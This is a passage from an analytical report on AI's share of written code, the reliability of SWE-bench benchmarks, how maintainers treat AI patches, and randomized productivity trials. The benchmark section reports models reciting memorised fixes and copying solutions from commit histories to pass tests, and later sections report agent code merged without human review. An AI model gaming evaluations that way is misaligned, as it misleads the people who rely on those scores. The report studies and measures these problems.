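Surveys of ordinary developers give lower shares, though by differing amounts. DX, which studies developer productivity, asks people at more than 500 organisations each quarter how much of their merged code AI wrote. Reock reports in *AI-generated merged code holds steady at ~30%* that the average rose from 22% in the last quarter of 2025 to 27.4% in the first quarter of 2026, and from 24.1% to 30.8% among daily AI users. He had expected a larger rise because much better models came out in November and December, and he suspects that most teams hadn't yet changed how they work.

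A survey by Sonar, which sells tools for checking code, put the share at 42% for 2025. EconoTimes' *Google Says AI Generated 75% of Its New Code* (2026) reports that 979 people answered the question, which covered code AI had "generated or significantly assisted", and that everyone surveyed had used AI at work in the past year. Both the wording and the sample would push Sonar's figure above DX's. The respondents also predicted 55% for 2026 and 65% for 2027. Sonar's next survey puts the average at 65%, according to NewsBreak's *AI-Generated Code Outpaces Developers' Ability to Verify It, Sonar Report Finds*. If the two samples are comparable, developers reached the level they had forecast for 2027 before that year began.

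Other surveys from 2026 gave broadly similar figures. *AI-Generated Code Hits 47% of All New Code* (Cross, 2026) takes its figure from a survey by JetBrains, which makes programming tools. Inc. Russia reports on an August survey by the outsourcing company BairesDev of 705 developers in more than 60 countries, in which 42% used AI to write at least half their code, up from 12% a year earlier. Managers gave higher estimates in a survey for the software company New Relic, where 67% of 200 American technology decision-makers put AI's share of their organisation's weekly output between 51% and 75%. EconoTimes warns against averaging these figures into a share for the whole industry, because they describe different people and different code.

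AI also writes nearly all the code on some teams outside the AI companies. Thomas Dohmke, who ran GitHub until 2025, says in ODSC's *Thomas Dohmke on AI Coding Agents and the Future of Software Engineering* that AI already writes more than 90% of his own teams' code, a level he once expected to take years to reach.

Researchers can estimate AI's share of public code without relying on anyone's memory. Nolan cites a study in *Science* that estimated AI wrote about 29% of the Python functions that people in the United States put on GitHub, and a smaller share in other countries. The study was published in January 2026, but the code probably dates from around the end of 2024. The 29% estimate is therefore hard to compare with surveys from 2026, and it predates most of the agents now in use.

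More recent estimates count pull requests that carry a coding agent's signature. Amplifying's *State of the Coding Agent Market* (2026) reports that 30.1% of public pull requests across 32 programming languages had one in October 2026. Swift had the highest share, at 42.6%. The share was lower in a separate sample of 1,805 recent pull requests, at 21%, perhaps because that sample covered a different mix of projects.

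Amplifying treats its counts as minimums. Much of the work people do with OpenAI's Codex agent on their own machines leaves no public trace, and one common way of merging removes Claude Code's signature. Trends in signatures can also mislead, because companies change how their tools sign commits, and such a change can look like a surge in use. Cursor, a code editor with built-in agents, signed almost no commits before February 2026 and then roughly a million a month through the spring, after its maker began attributing work to AI.

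### Did the 90% forecast come true?

Ryan Greenblatt examined Amodei's forecast in Redwood Research's *Is 90% of code at Anthropic being written by AIs?*, a little over seven months after Amodei made it. By then Amodei had twice implied that he had been right. In September 2025 he said that Claude wrote "70, 80, 90%" of the code at Anthropic. He later told Marc Benioff, the head of Salesforce, that the prediction was "absolutely true" within Anthropic. When Benioff asked whether he meant all of Anthropic's code, Amodei said it was true on many teams but "not uniformly". Journalists mostly reported the "absolutely true" remark without the qualification.

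Greenblatt drew on Amodei's statements and on private conversations with Anthropic employees. He concluded that AI wrote about 90% of merged lines on a minority of teams and roughly 50% across the company. He thought the share of all code that had been of any use, including scripts that people ran once, was probably closer to 90% than to 50%, though hard to measure. The invented project above has a similar spread.

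The forecast was false even under the rule he chose, which favoured Amodei by looking only at Anthropic, although "the code" could easily mean everyone's. He counted the kinds of code that employees write or might have written, probably measured by what they merged, and left out code that AI produces while training and code that serves as training data. He also counted extra work, so if staff now had AI build many more web pages for viewing experiment results than they would have built by hand, all of that code went into AI's share.

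Greenblatt also estimated how wrong Amodei's forecast was. He read "three to six months" as roughly a 65% chance of reaching 90% within six months, and he expected it to take 9 to 15 months. On those assumptions, he estimated that his own forecast would have beaten Amodei's by a little over one bit. One bit is a likelihood ratio of 2, so someone who had trusted the two men equally should then have trusted Greenblatt about twice as much on this kind of question, which is a modest penalty for Amodei. Greenblatt was more troubled that Amodei hadn't plainly admitted the miss, and he asked Anthropic to publish a precise figure in an official document. Its June 2026 report largely did so, but the prospectus was a step back because it didn't define "contributions".

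The AI-written share of Anthropic's merged code was above 80% in May 2026, fourteen months after Amodei's forecast. If a "contribution" in the prospectus is similar to a merged line, the share passed 90% by September, at most eighteen months after the forecast. So Amodei's forecast for his own company was probably right about the direction but two to three times too fast, and even Greenblatt's estimate of 9 to 15 months may have been slightly short. Anthropic's attribution records have gaps, so the share could have passed 90% somewhat earlier.

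The forecast failed by a wide margin across the industry. ITPro's *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei's prediction about AI in software development* found nothing close to 90% at the six-month mark. Its best comparisons were old statements from Google (more than 25%) and from Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, who had guessed "maybe 20%, 30%" in April.

| Reading of the forecast | By September 2025 | By autumn 2026 |
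|---|---|---|
| Merged lines on some Anthropic teams | True | True |
| All useful code at Anthropic, including scripts | Possibly true | True, on the leaders' estimates |
| Merged lines across Anthropic | False, at about 50% | Probably true |
| Code across the software industry | False | False, with survey averages of 47% and 65% |

Amodei's companion prediction, that AI might be writing "essentially all of the code" by March 2026, is harder to call wrong because, as Greenblatt stresses, he said "may". People often quote him as if he had said "will". It didn't happen across the industry, where developers in DX's survey put AI's share at 27.4% that quarter.

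### Why a high share fits both forecasts

Nobody knows how to convert a share of code into a gain in productivity. Greenblatt guessed that even if AI wrote 90% of Anthropic's code, the company's engineers would be less than twice as productive, because AI makes it easy to produce large amounts of low-value code. A reader replied that good organisations hold developers responsible for the quality of the code they merge, so if AI wrote 90% of merged code, a gain below fourfold would be surprising. Every figure in this section is consistent with both positions.

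A high AI share doesn't show that people type less code. An engineer who used to write 100 lines a day reaches a 90% AI share if she writes 10 lines and AI writes 90, but also if she still writes 100 and AI adds 900. Anthropic's engineers were merging about eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024, so the fifth or less that Claude didn't write could have been as much as 1.6 times an engineer's entire earlier output. The hand-written amount was surely lower, because ordinary programs generated some of the code Claude didn't write, and Anthropic describes its engineers as directing and reviewing instead of typing.

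Even a share near 100% would fit the generalist forecast if engineers still specified and checked the work. Greenblatt expected AI to write 90% of Anthropic's code within months, but his median date for full automation of research engineering at the leading AI company was around the start of 2032. Anthropic has also kept hiring, growing from 940 employees at the end of 2024 to 5,300 in September 2026, according to Infobae, though those figures cover every kind of job.

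The share was more informative in early 2025, when Claude wrote almost none of Anthropic's merged code. A sceptic could reasonably have doubted then that it would pass 80% within fifteen months, and anyone who doubted this should since have moved towards the insider forecast. Further increases would add little more evidence. An observer might now expect AI to write at least 95% of merged code at some leading AI company by the end of 2027 with 98% probability under the insider forecast and 90% under the generalist one, so seeing this happen would give a likelihood ratio of only 1.09.

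If engineers at the companies with the best agents were still writing half their code by hand at the end of 2027, that would be strong evidence against the insider forecast. But the published figures already make such a low AI share very unlikely.

### Code that no human edits or reads

A stricter measure would distinguish the two forecasts better. It would count only merged code that AI wrote and that no human edited or read line by line. In the invented project, an agent wrote 500 merged lines that nobody changed. If a maintainer read 400 of them line by line before merging, the strict share is 100 of 1,000 lines, or 10%, though the project could advertise a share of 92%.

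The share of code merged without human review separates the two forecasts better because it reflects trust in the agents as well as their output. A company that has largely automated coding should be able to merge most changes based on tests and AI review. If engineers still have to read everything, they are still doing much of the work, as the generalist forecast implies. An observer might give a 50% chance under the insider forecast, and 10% under the generalist one, that a leading AI company will merge most of its production code this way by the end of 2027 with no rise in serious faults. Those numbers are guesses, but with that ratio of 5, seeing it happen would raise her probability for the insider forecast from 25% to about 63%. If it didn't happen by then, her probability would fall to about 16%.

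Nobody publishes the strict share, and the limited evidence is mixed. Google's 75% consists of code that engineers approved, though a person can approve a change without reading every line. In a survey of 377 engineers and team leaders by LeadDev, a publisher for software managers, 82% said that staff still check most or all AI-written code by hand, Inc. Russia reports. Yet 58% understood only the general intent of that code, and 11% mainly checked that it ran and passed its tests, so a good deal of what companies call review already falls short of reading the code.

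Review appears even less strict in public projects. Amplifying sampled 268 merged pull requests by agents, from projects that belonged to organisations or had at least some following, and found that 56% had no human reviewer other than the author. The sample is small, and the author may well have read the code before submitting it. Most changes by Codex and by another agent, Devin, were merged without review by a second person, while people reviewed nearly all changes by GitHub's Copilot agent.

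At Anthropic, an automated reviewer now reads proposed changes before they merge. The company tested it on past changes and found that it would have caught about a third of the bugs behind earlier incidents on its claude.ai website. Human engineers had missed those bugs, so the result supports adding AI review to human review, but it doesn't show what would happen without human review. ITPro also lists a trial service from Anthropic whose agents can approve changes automatically. Anthropic warns that the service may miss bugs and security holes.

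A careless company could raise the strict share overnight by telling people to stop reading the code, which is why the condition about faults matters. Prototypes that nobody depends on would also have to be excluded. The strict share could also understate what agents can do, because an AI company might keep reading their code for security reasons long after it had stopped finding mistakes. Amodei has made a bolder claim that doesn't depend on counting lines. In January 2026, Nolan reports, he said that the industry might be six to twelve months from AI doing most or all of a software engineer's work from start to finish, a window that closes in January 2027.

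## Judging whether AI can resolve real repository issues

A high share of AI-written code doesn't show that the code solved anyone's problem. Issue benchmarks are better evidence, because each task starts from a fault that somebody reported. AI companies have routinely announced new models with a score on SWE-bench, the best-known of these benchmarks. Those scores rose from about 2% to about 80% in under two and a half years, so it matters what they measure.

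### How a past issue becomes a test

SWE-bench is built from merged pull requests in popular Python projects. Each one fixed a reported issue and also changed the project's tests. For example, a programmer might fix a bug that put the previous day's date on invoices for an online shop's customers in New Zealand. To turn that fix into a benchmark problem, a researcher would restore the repository to its state just before the fix. The AI system gets the code and the text of the complaint, and it writes a patch, which is a set of edits to the files. It never sees the programmer's fix or tests.

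The grading software applies the patch and runs two groups of tests:

- Tests that failed before the programmer's fix and passed after it, such as her check that an Auckland invoice carries the right date. These have to start passing.
- Tests that passed both before and after her fix, which protect the rest of the shop's code. These have to keep passing.

The system gets credit only if every test passes. Nobody reads the patch.

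This is much closer to a programmer's job than the self-contained contest problems of LiveCodeBench Pro, because the system has to find its way around a large codebase. But someone has already decided that the complaint describes a fault worth fixing. Brand and Denain (2025) point out in *What skills does SWE-bench Verified evaluate?* that the selection also favours small repairs. SWE-bench Verified is a set of 500 problems that software engineers picked after checking 1,699 from the original benchmark. The engineers estimated that someone who knew the code could fix 39% of the 500 in under 15 minutes and another 52% within an hour, and that only three would take more than four hours.

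Those estimates may be low. METR had engineers attempt four of the 15-minute problems, which took them 8, 26, 67 and 84 minutes, though the engineers may not have known the code. The set is also narrow. Nearly half of the problems come from Django, a framework for building websites, and half of the issues in the set date from 2020 or earlier.

### From 2% to the ceiling

In October 2023 the best AI model resolved 1.96% of the 2,294 issues in the original SWE-bench. In August 2024, when OpenAI released the Verified set, its GPT-4o model resolved 33.2% of the issues in that set. The two scores aren't strictly comparable, because engineers had removed many issues with unclear descriptions or unfair tests to create Verified. Scores also depend heavily on the scaffold, the software through which a model opens files, edits them and runs commands. With a different scaffold, GPT-4o scored 23%.

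By August 2025 the best score on the Verified set was 74.9%, but over the next six months it rose only to 80.9%. OpenAI investigated whether the models or the problems were limiting scores, and published the results in *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026). At least six experienced engineers reviewed each of the 138 problems that OpenAI's o3 model did not consistently solve in 64 attempts. They found serious faults in the tests or the description for 59.4% of these problems.

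The most common flaw, found in 35.5% of the 138 problems, was tests that required a particular implementation. In one problem, the tests load a function called `get_annotation`, a name that doesn't appear in the issue, so a system that fixes the bug but gives the function another name fails. In another 18.8%, the tests checked for things that the description didn't ask for. For example, one programmer had fixed three bugs in a single pull request. The problem description covered only one of them, but the tests checked all three.

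If 59.4% of the 138 problems are faulty, then 82 problems, or about 16% of the full set, are faulty. A system that solved every sound problem and no faulty one would score about 84%, so a score of 80.9% left little room for measurable improvement. Brand and Denain had earlier estimated the faulty share at only 5% to 10%, based on 40 problems that the leading systems had all failed.

OpenAI also found that models had seen some of the answers. GPT-5.2 solved 31 problems that OpenAI considered almost impossible to solve from the description alone. GPT-5.2's written reasoning for one problem included a setting that the hidden tests required and that Django's developers added in a later version. OpenAI then had GPT-5 question one model each from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google for up to 15 turns per problem. All three could reproduce details of some problems or their solutions. Google's model recited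 one fix, including the line numbers, when given only the problem's identifier.

Faulty tests lower SWE-bench Verified scores and memorised answers raise them, and nobody knows which effect is larger. OpenAI stopped reporting Verified scores in February 2026 and recommended a harder successor, SWE-bench Pro. *Evaluating AI Progress on SWE-Bench Pro*, from the Center for AI Safety, notes that the new benchmark's public set has 731 tasks in four programming languages, compared with one in Verified.

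OpenAI recommended SWE-bench Pro for less than a year before withdrawing the recommendation in *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*. The best score on the public set rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. An automatic filter flagged 286 suspicious tasks. AI agents working with a human researcher judged 200 of them broken (27.4% of the public set), and a separate panel of engineers, five per task, judged 249 broken (34.1%). Overall, OpenAI estimates that about 30% of the tasks are broken.

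These figures imply that the best system passed many broken tasks. If 27.4% of tasks are broken, only 72.6% are sound, so at least 7.7 percentage points of its 80.3% score must come from broken ones. On the engineers' count, the minimum is 14. Some of those passes probably involved no cheating, because one kind of broken task has tests so weak that an incomplete fix passes, but others did. The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* reports that the rating company Artificial Analysis had already dropped the benchmark after finding that some models copied solutions from the projects' commit histories.

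An independent audit supports OpenAI's estimate. *SWE-bench Pro is even worse* checked the whole set and found 15% to 24% of tasks unsolvable as written. OpenAI's 30% also includes tasks with weak tests, which don't make a task unsolvable. Without the tasks that OpenAI's reviewers faulted mainly for weak tests, their two counts fall to about 23% and 25%.

The rise in scores still reflects some real improvement. OpenAI found much less memorisation on SWE-bench Pro than on the Verified set, and no model could recite a complete fix. Broken tasks can't explain a gain of 57 points, since they make up only about 30% of the set. AI systems can probably now fix most small, well-described faults when good tests define what counts as fixed.

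### What maintainers would accept

A patch that corrected the shop's date only on the invoice page could pass every test in the benchmark, but the maintainer might still send it back because other pages use the same faulty function. METR's *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (2026) reports an experiment on how often this happens to AI-written patches.

METR recruited four active maintainers from three projects in the Verified set: two from scikit-learn (a machine-learning library), one from Sphinx (a documentation generator) and one from pytest (a testing tool). These projects account for 95 of the 500 problems. The maintainers reviewed 296 patches by five AI models: Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Claude 4 Opus, Claude 4.5 Sonnet and GPT-5. They also reviewed 47 patches by the human programmers who originally fixed the issues. METR didn't tell the maintainers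 who or what had written each patch, though they might have guessed from the style or remembered the human fix.

The maintainers worked on GitHub, as they normally do, and either accepted each patch or asked for changes and gave the main reason. They couldn't run the project's usual automatic checks on such old versions of the code, so METR told them that the patches had passed the benchmark's tests. METR also asked them to overlook missing tests, which favoured the AI models. In the main analysis, METR counted every patch that failed the benchmark's tests as rejected. That seems fair, since a side check of 27 issues found only one where a valid patch had failed the tests.

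The maintainers accepted only 68% of the human patches, even though all of them had once been merged. They rated the average human patch as about 90% of the way to being acceptable, so many of the rejections were probably matters of taste. METR therefore adjusted each model's result:

Adjusted score = share of the model's patches accepted ÷ share of human patches accepted

A model with a raw acceptance rate of 34% gets an adjusted score of 50% (34 ÷ 68, the baseline rate). The adjustment assumes that maintainers reject good AI patches about as often as good human ones. The baseline is also uncertain because it comes from only 47 patches. The usual formula gives it a 95% interval of about 55% to 81%, so the adjusted score could be between 42% and 62%.

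After adjusting for the maintainers' inconsistency, the models scored on average 24.2 percentage points lower with maintainers than on the automatic tests, with a standard error of 2.7 points. Without the adjustment, the gap was 34.9 points. Even with it, roughly half of the patches that passed the tests would not have been merged. The difference is larger when expressed as a time horizon. METR estimated that Claude 4.5 Sonnet had a 50% chance of passing the tests on problems that take a person about 50 minutes, but a 50% chance of satisfying a maintainer only on problems that take about 8 minutes. Both estimates are rough because the benchmark has few long problems.

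The study provides little evidence about whether the gap between test scores and acceptance is growing, which people who forecast from trends need to know. Adjusted acceptance rose 9.6 points a year more slowly than test scores, with a standard error of 5.5. When METR kept only the models that had been the best available at their release, the difference shrank to 4.1 points, with a standard error of 12.1. In scikit-learn, acceptance rose faster than test scores. METR calls these results weak evidence that acceptance is improving more slowly.

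*Are LLMs not getting better?* fitted several lines to METR's acceptance rates, found that a flat one predicted them best, and concluded that AI had not improved at programming for over a year. The flat line's prediction error was 0.0100, against 0.0129 for a gentle upward slope. With so few models in the data, a flat line can easily have the lowest error by chance.

The reasons for rejection did change between models. Maintainers accepted few more patches from Claude 4 Opus than from Claude 3.7 Sonnet, but many patches that would earlier have failed the tests now passed them and fell short only on code quality, for example because the code was wordy or ignored the project's conventions. Claude 4.5 Sonnet then improved mainly on quality, where GPT-5 was much weaker than Anthropic's models. Other patches passed the tests, but maintainers rejected them for the more serious reason that they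 broke something else or didn't fix the issue.

METR doesn't claim that the models were incapable of satisfying a maintainer. Each had one attempt and no feedback, while a human programmer usually reads the maintainer's comments and tries again. METR thinks better instructions could remove many of the quality problems. The newest model in the study was Claude 4.5 Sonnet, from September 2025, so the results don't show how large the gap between test scores and usefulness is now. But they are strong evidence that test scores overstated how useful AI was up to that date, which makes METR's finding that AI slowed down experienced developers in early 2025 a little less surprising.

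### Pull requests in public projects

Decisions about real pull requests offer more recent evidence. Many researchers use AIDev, a dataset of pull requests that coding agents opened on GitHub. Its fourth version contains 2.7 million pull requests, including 71,677 in repositories with more than 100 stars (user bookmarks).

The acceptance rate for AI agents' pull requests depends heavily on which ones a researcher counts. *Why Are Agentic Pull Requests Merged or Rejected?* (Peralta, Hoshi and colleagues, 2026) included only the 9,799 on which a human had commented, and 63% of those were merged. *How Do AI Coding Agents Contribute to Software Development?* (Mazloomzadeh, Morovati and Khomh, 2026) covered 9,428 in popular Python projects up to November 2025, and 77% were merged. But OpenAI's Codex agent had opened almost two-thirds of this second set, and maintainers merged 90% of its requests,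 compared with about 55% for the other four agents combined.

Acceptance rates can vary widely even for a single agent. GitHub's Copilot agent has a rate of 45% in *A Task-Level Evaluation of AI Agents in Open-Source Projects* (2026) and 68% in *Comparing AI Coding Agents* (2026), which used only closed pull requests that someone other than the creator had commented on or reviewed. *A Task-Level Evaluation* also found that maintainers accept changes to documentation and build settings more readily than bug fixes and new features. Bug fixes are the closest match to SWE-bench, and in *Understanding the Rejection of Fixes Generated by Agentic Pull Requests* (2026), projects rejected 46% of 3,225 bug fixes by agents other than Codex.

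More recent merge rates are higher. Amplifying put them at 91.6% for Claude Code, 86.4% for Codex and 68.4% for Copilot in autumn 2026. These rates may depend as much on the people using the agents as on the agents themselves, because a developer can discard an agent's bad attempts and open a pull request only for a good one. If an agent fails half the time and its user submits only the successes, its merge rate could still be above 90%. AIDev can't be used to correct for this selection effect because, as *When AI Teammates Meet Code Review* (2026) notes, it doesn't separate pull requests that an agent submitted on its own from those that a person asked for.

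Comparing agents with humans in the same project keeps differences between projects from distorting the result. Barrak, Ksontini and Wehbe (2026), in *Do AI Coding Agents Write Infrastructure as Code Like Humans?*, studied 349,156 pull requests that change the files describing a system's servers, networks and permissions. Some came from developers' own accounts but carried traces of an agent in their commits. Overall, projects merged 87.4% of these agent-assisted requests, compared with 78.9% of human ones. Within the same project, however, agent-assisted requests had a merge rate 4 percentage points lower than human ones.

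Both results can be true because agents do more of their work in lenient projects than humans do. For example, one project might merge 95% of human requests and 91% of agent requests, while a stricter one merges 60% and 56%. If humans divide their requests equally between the two, their overall rate is 77.5%. If agents send nine-tenths of theirs to the lenient project, their overall rate is 87.5%, although their rate is lower in each project. For requests that agents openly signed, Barrak and colleagues found a larger shortfall of 8.4 points, even after allowing for the type of change. The cause could be worse code or maintainers' distrust of AI, and the data can't separate the two.

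*Reviewing Beyond the Change* (2026) cites a similar result for Claude Code. Projects merged pull requests written with it less often than those the same developers wrote themselves in the same projects. Because the developers are the same, the difference can't be explained by less skilled programmers using agents more.

A rejection doesn't always mean that the agent failed. Peralta and colleagues read 353 rejected requests and found a clear technical failure in only 35.7%. Another 31.2% were rejected for procedural reasons, such as being duplicates or tests of the system, and the remaining 33.1% had no stated reason. These proportions suggest that agents clearly failed in about 13% of all requests in the dataset, or up to 25% if every unexplained rejection was also a failure.

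A merge also doesn't always mean success. In 15.4% of the merged requests that Peralta and colleagues read, reviewers had to give feedback or make corrections themselves. In *Merged, Not Measured*, Qi, Li and colleagues (2026) studied agents' changes that were meant to make software faster, and re-ran 30 that maintainers had merged. Eighteen achieved the claimed improvement, three fell short of it, and nine brought no significant gain or made performance worse. Fourteen of the 30 also changed how the program behaved on inputs that no test covered. The researchers found that a project's history with an agent predicted acceptance better than anything they measured about the tests or evidence in the change itself.

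Some projects hardly review agents' work at all. *Who Finishes the Job?* (2026) cites a finding that 61.4% of agent pull requests had no record of human review. Review may have become more common since then, as *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World* (2026) reports that the unreviewed share fell from over 50% to about 12% by February 2026, slightly below the share for human pull requests. This is hard to reconcile with Amplifying's later finding that most merged agent pull requests had no second human reviewer, though the samples differ and the definitions of review may too. A study cited in *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026) found that human reviewers go through 11.8% more rounds with AI-generated code than with human-written code.

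Trends in merge rates are also hard to interpret. Mazloomzadeh and colleagues divided each project's period of agent use into four equal parts and found that acceptance stayed fairly stable. But developers may give an agent harder tasks once it has done well on easy ones, so its merge rate could stay flat even as the agent gets much better.

### Harder benchmarks and one very large job

Qi and colleagues describe several newer benchmarks that require more than passing a test. An AI system must make real software run faster, and its result is compared with an expert's. In 2025, agents solved under 5% of the 102 tasks in GSO and achieved less than 0.23 times the experts' speed-up on the 498 tasks in SWE-fficiency. A system can't get a top score by making the smallest change that works, so these benchmarks should take longer to saturate. But the 2025 scores may no longer hold, since scores on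 SWE-bench Pro rose from 23% to 80% in eight months. The tasks also come from real, mostly public code, so models can learn the answers here too.

In May 2026, Jarred Sumner used Claude to translate Bun, the widely used program he created for running and packaging JavaScript code, from the programming language Zig to Rust. The job was far larger than anything in these benchmarks. Many of Bun's crashes came from mistakes in managing memory, which Zig leaves to programmers. Rust catches many of those mistakes before the program runs. In *Rewriting Bun in Rust* (2026), Sumner says the translation covered all 535,496 lines and took 11 days. He thinks a small team would have needed a year to do it by hand.

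Sumner began by spending about three hours with Claude on a guide to translating Zig patterns into Rust. After a trial on three files, he ran up to 64 copies of Claude at once to translate all 1,448. Two more copies checked each piece of code; they saw only the change and were told to find faults in it. At one point the copies began undoing each other's work, and Sumner had to forbid the commands that caused this. The translation took about two days, according to The Pragmatic Engineer's *What can we learn from Bun’s rapid Rust rewrite with AI?*, and at the end none of the code ran. Claude then spent about 12 hours fixing some 1,600 errors that stopped the program from building, and much of the remaining time getting Bun's tests to pass.

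Sumner reports that Claude Code has run on the Rust version of Bun since 17 June, and that hardly anyone noticed the change. Willison (2026), a programmer who writes about AI, inspected his own copy of Claude Code and found convincing signs that it used the Rust version. Sumner's account of how smoothly the work went deserves some caution, because he works for Anthropic, which bought Bun in December 2025, and had used an Anthropic model before its release. But the code is public and anyone can test it.

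A port like this suits AI unusually well. The old program specifies exactly what the new one should do, so nobody has to work out what users want. Bun's tests make about a million checks, and they worked on the new version unchanged because they are written in TypeScript, not Zig. Agents could translate many files at once with little need to agree on a design, because Sumner had decided to keep the existing design. He also knew the code better than anyone and spent most of the 11 days watching the agents and correcting their instructions.

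In the Bun port, AI changed far more than the 20,000 lines in the first stage of FutureSearch's forecast of later dates, which is a reason to doubt that size alone is a serious obstacle. But FutureSearch expected the longest delay at the next stage, where AI must work from a vague description without ready-made tests. The port had both an exact description and an excellent set of tests.

### The version of the question that still separates the forecasts

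AI can already resolve real repository issues, if that means it can usually fix a small, clearly described fault and pass existing tests. That also fits the generalist forecast, as long as engineers still choose the issues, write the tests and judge the patches. Raw merge rates are weak evidence too, because they depend on which projects agents work in and which attempts their users submit.

A more informative comparison would give agents and human engineers the same new issues, posted after the AI model's training ended so that it can't have seen the answers. Both could ask questions and respond to comments from a maintainer, who wouldn't know which of them had written the code. Some tasks would take an engineer a week and come with only an ordinary user's request and no tests. The researchers would record how many hours people spent helping each side, because an agent that needs a day of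 guidance for every day of work hasn't automated much. METR has suggested part of this, comparing how long agents and humans take to finish a patch.

The table gives one observer's invented probabilities for four results by the end of 2027:

| Result | If the insider forecast is right | If the generalist forecast is right | Likelihood ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI passes 95% of the sound tasks on a repaired issue benchmark | 98% | 93% | 1.05 |
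| A company outside the AI industry ports a program of Bun's size within a month, using existing tests | 97% | 90% | 1.08 |
| Maintainers accept agents' fixes for new one-hour issues as often as engineers' fixes | 85% | 50% | 1.7 |
| Maintainers accept agents' work on week-long tasks without supplied tests as often as engineers' work, with under an hour of human help per task | 55% | 10% | 5.5 |

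If she initially gives the insider forecast a 25% probability, the first result would raise it only to 26%, while the last would raise it to 65%. If researchers ran the week-long comparison and the agents fell short, it would drop to about 14%. Other people will choose different probabilities, but the ratio should rise as the tasks get longer and come without supplied tests, because the two sides disagree about whether AI will be able to do those tasks.

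## Measuring developer productivity with randomized trials

An AI system can write a patch that a maintainer accepts and still save no time, because the programmer may spend longer instructing it and checking its work than she would have spent writing the patch herself. To measure how much AI speeds up coding, researchers need to know how long the same work would have taken without it. They can't observe this directly, because a programmer who has fixed a bug with AI can't go back and fix it for the first time without AI.

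Comparing tasks done with AI to tasks done without it can give a badly wrong estimate of how much time AI saves. Suppose a programmer uses AI for her one-hour tasks but not for her six-hour tasks. Her tasks with AI will take a sixth as long as the others, even if AI made no difference to any of them. Comparing people who use AI with people who don't has a similar problem, because keen programmers tend to adopt new tools first. Randomized trials avoid both selection effects by assigning AI use at random.

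### What chance can decide

Researchers can have a developer list the tasks she plans to do, then randomly choose which ones she may use AI on. Because her tasks where AI is allowed are compared with her own tasks where it isn't, differences in skill between developers matter little, and a trial can work with few people. But she knows about the randomization when she writes the list, so she may leave off tasks she is unwilling to do without AI.

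Researchers can also randomly assign each developer to work with or without AI for weeks or months. This captures the effects of habits that affect a whole working week, such as running several agents at once. It needs many more participants because some programmers are much faster than others, and developers who don't want to risk being assigned to work without AI can decline to join.

Researchers can also give every participant the same exercise and randomly assign their tools. Participants then can't choose tasks that suit AI, and the results are easy to compare. But the exercise may not resemble developers' actual work.

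### Trials of early assistants

In their 2023 trial of GitHub's Copilot, Peng and colleagues gave developers a fixed exercise, which was to write a very basic JavaScript web server that passed tests they could see. Developers with Copilot took 56% less time, making them about 2.3 times as fast. Paradis and colleagues also set an artificial task in Google's internal trial and found a 21% time saving, which means developers were about 1.27 times as fast. In *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*, Becker, Rush and colleagues (2025) point out that the web server is unlike most software work and probably resembles a lot of the code in AI models' training data.

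Cui and colleagues randomized access to Copilot among 4,867 developers doing their ordinary jobs at Microsoft, Accenture and a Fortune 100 company. Those with access completed 26% more tasks. *Engineering Signals of Human-AI Collaboration in the Agentic Coding Era* (2026) cites their estimates that weekly pull requests rose by 12.9–21.8% at Microsoft and 7.5–8.7% at Accenture. According to *One Developer Is All You Need* (2026), junior developers gained most, and senior developers who knew their codebase saw little or no measurable speed-up. However, Becker and colleagues note that AI can lead people to split one change into several smaller ones, which raises the number of pull requests without getting more done.

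These results are mainly of historical interest. *Agentic Delegation and the Language Frontier of Software Developers* (2026) notes that earlier research had tested tools that complete code or answer questions rather than agents. Microsoft and Google also sell coding assistants, and *Vibe Coding* (2026), a review of the field, identifies METR's 2025 trial as the first independent randomized trial among the studies it covers.

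### METR's early-2025 trial

METR recruited 16 experienced developers who regularly contributed to large open-source projects. On average, they had worked on their project for five years and made 1,500 commits to it. The projects were about ten years old, contained over 1.1 million lines of code, and had high standards for accepting changes. METR paid the developers $150 an hour.

Each developer listed real tasks, such as bug fixes and new features, that should take no more than two hours. After the developers forecast how long each task would take with and without AI, METR tossed a simulated coin to decide whether AI was allowed. Developers could use any tool, or none, on the tasks that allowed AI, and no generative AI on the rest. When AI was allowed, most used the code editor Cursor with Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet, which were among the best models available between February and June 2025.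 Developers usually recorded their screens, submitted their work for the project's normal review, and reported how long they had spent, including time on changes the reviewer asked for.

The developers completed 246 tasks, 136 with AI allowed and 110 without. METR defined the effect of AI as a change in time:

Change in time = (average time with AI allowed ÷ average time without AI) − 1

Before any adjustment, tasks took 34% longer on average when developers could use AI. But those tasks were also slightly harder, judging by the developers' own forecasts of how long they would take by hand. After adjusting for this, METR estimated an increase of 19%, with a 95% interval from 2% to 39%. The data are therefore good evidence of a slowdown but leave its size very uncertain.

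The developers had expected AI to cut their time by 24%, and after the study they believed it had cut it by 20%. Becker and colleagues had also asked 54 machine-learning experts and 34 economics experts to predict the result, and offered to pay them for accuracy. On average, the machine-learning experts predicted time savings of 38% and the economics experts predicted 39%.

### Why the developers were slower

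Becker and colleagues examined 20 possible explanations. They found evidence for five, evidence against six, and mixed, unclear or no evidence for the other nine:

| Evidence | Explanations |
|---|---|
| Probably contributed | Developers expected too much of AI; they knew their projects very well; the projects were large and complex; AI was unreliable; AI lacked unwritten knowledge of the project |
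| Unclear | Developers overused AI because they were in a study; the tasks were unrepresentative; tasks grew in scope; developers chose the order of their tasks; they traded speed for ease; the first version of their work was worse; they were less skilled with AI than most users; AI was slow to respond; better prompting or more computing power could have helped |
| Probably didn't contribute | An unfamiliar editor; cheating or too little use of AI; dropped tasks; the way METR measured time; the statistical method; outdated models |

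The explanations in the top row fit together. A developer who has made 1,500 commits to a project already knows where to look and what its conventions are, so AI saves her less searching than it would save a newcomer. Developers accepted fewer than 44% of AI's suggestions, and most said they had to make major changes to AI's code. In the screen recordings, they spent a smaller share of their time writing code and looking things up when they could use AI, but prompting, waiting and reviewing took more time than this saved. The slowdown was also larger on tasks they knew better.

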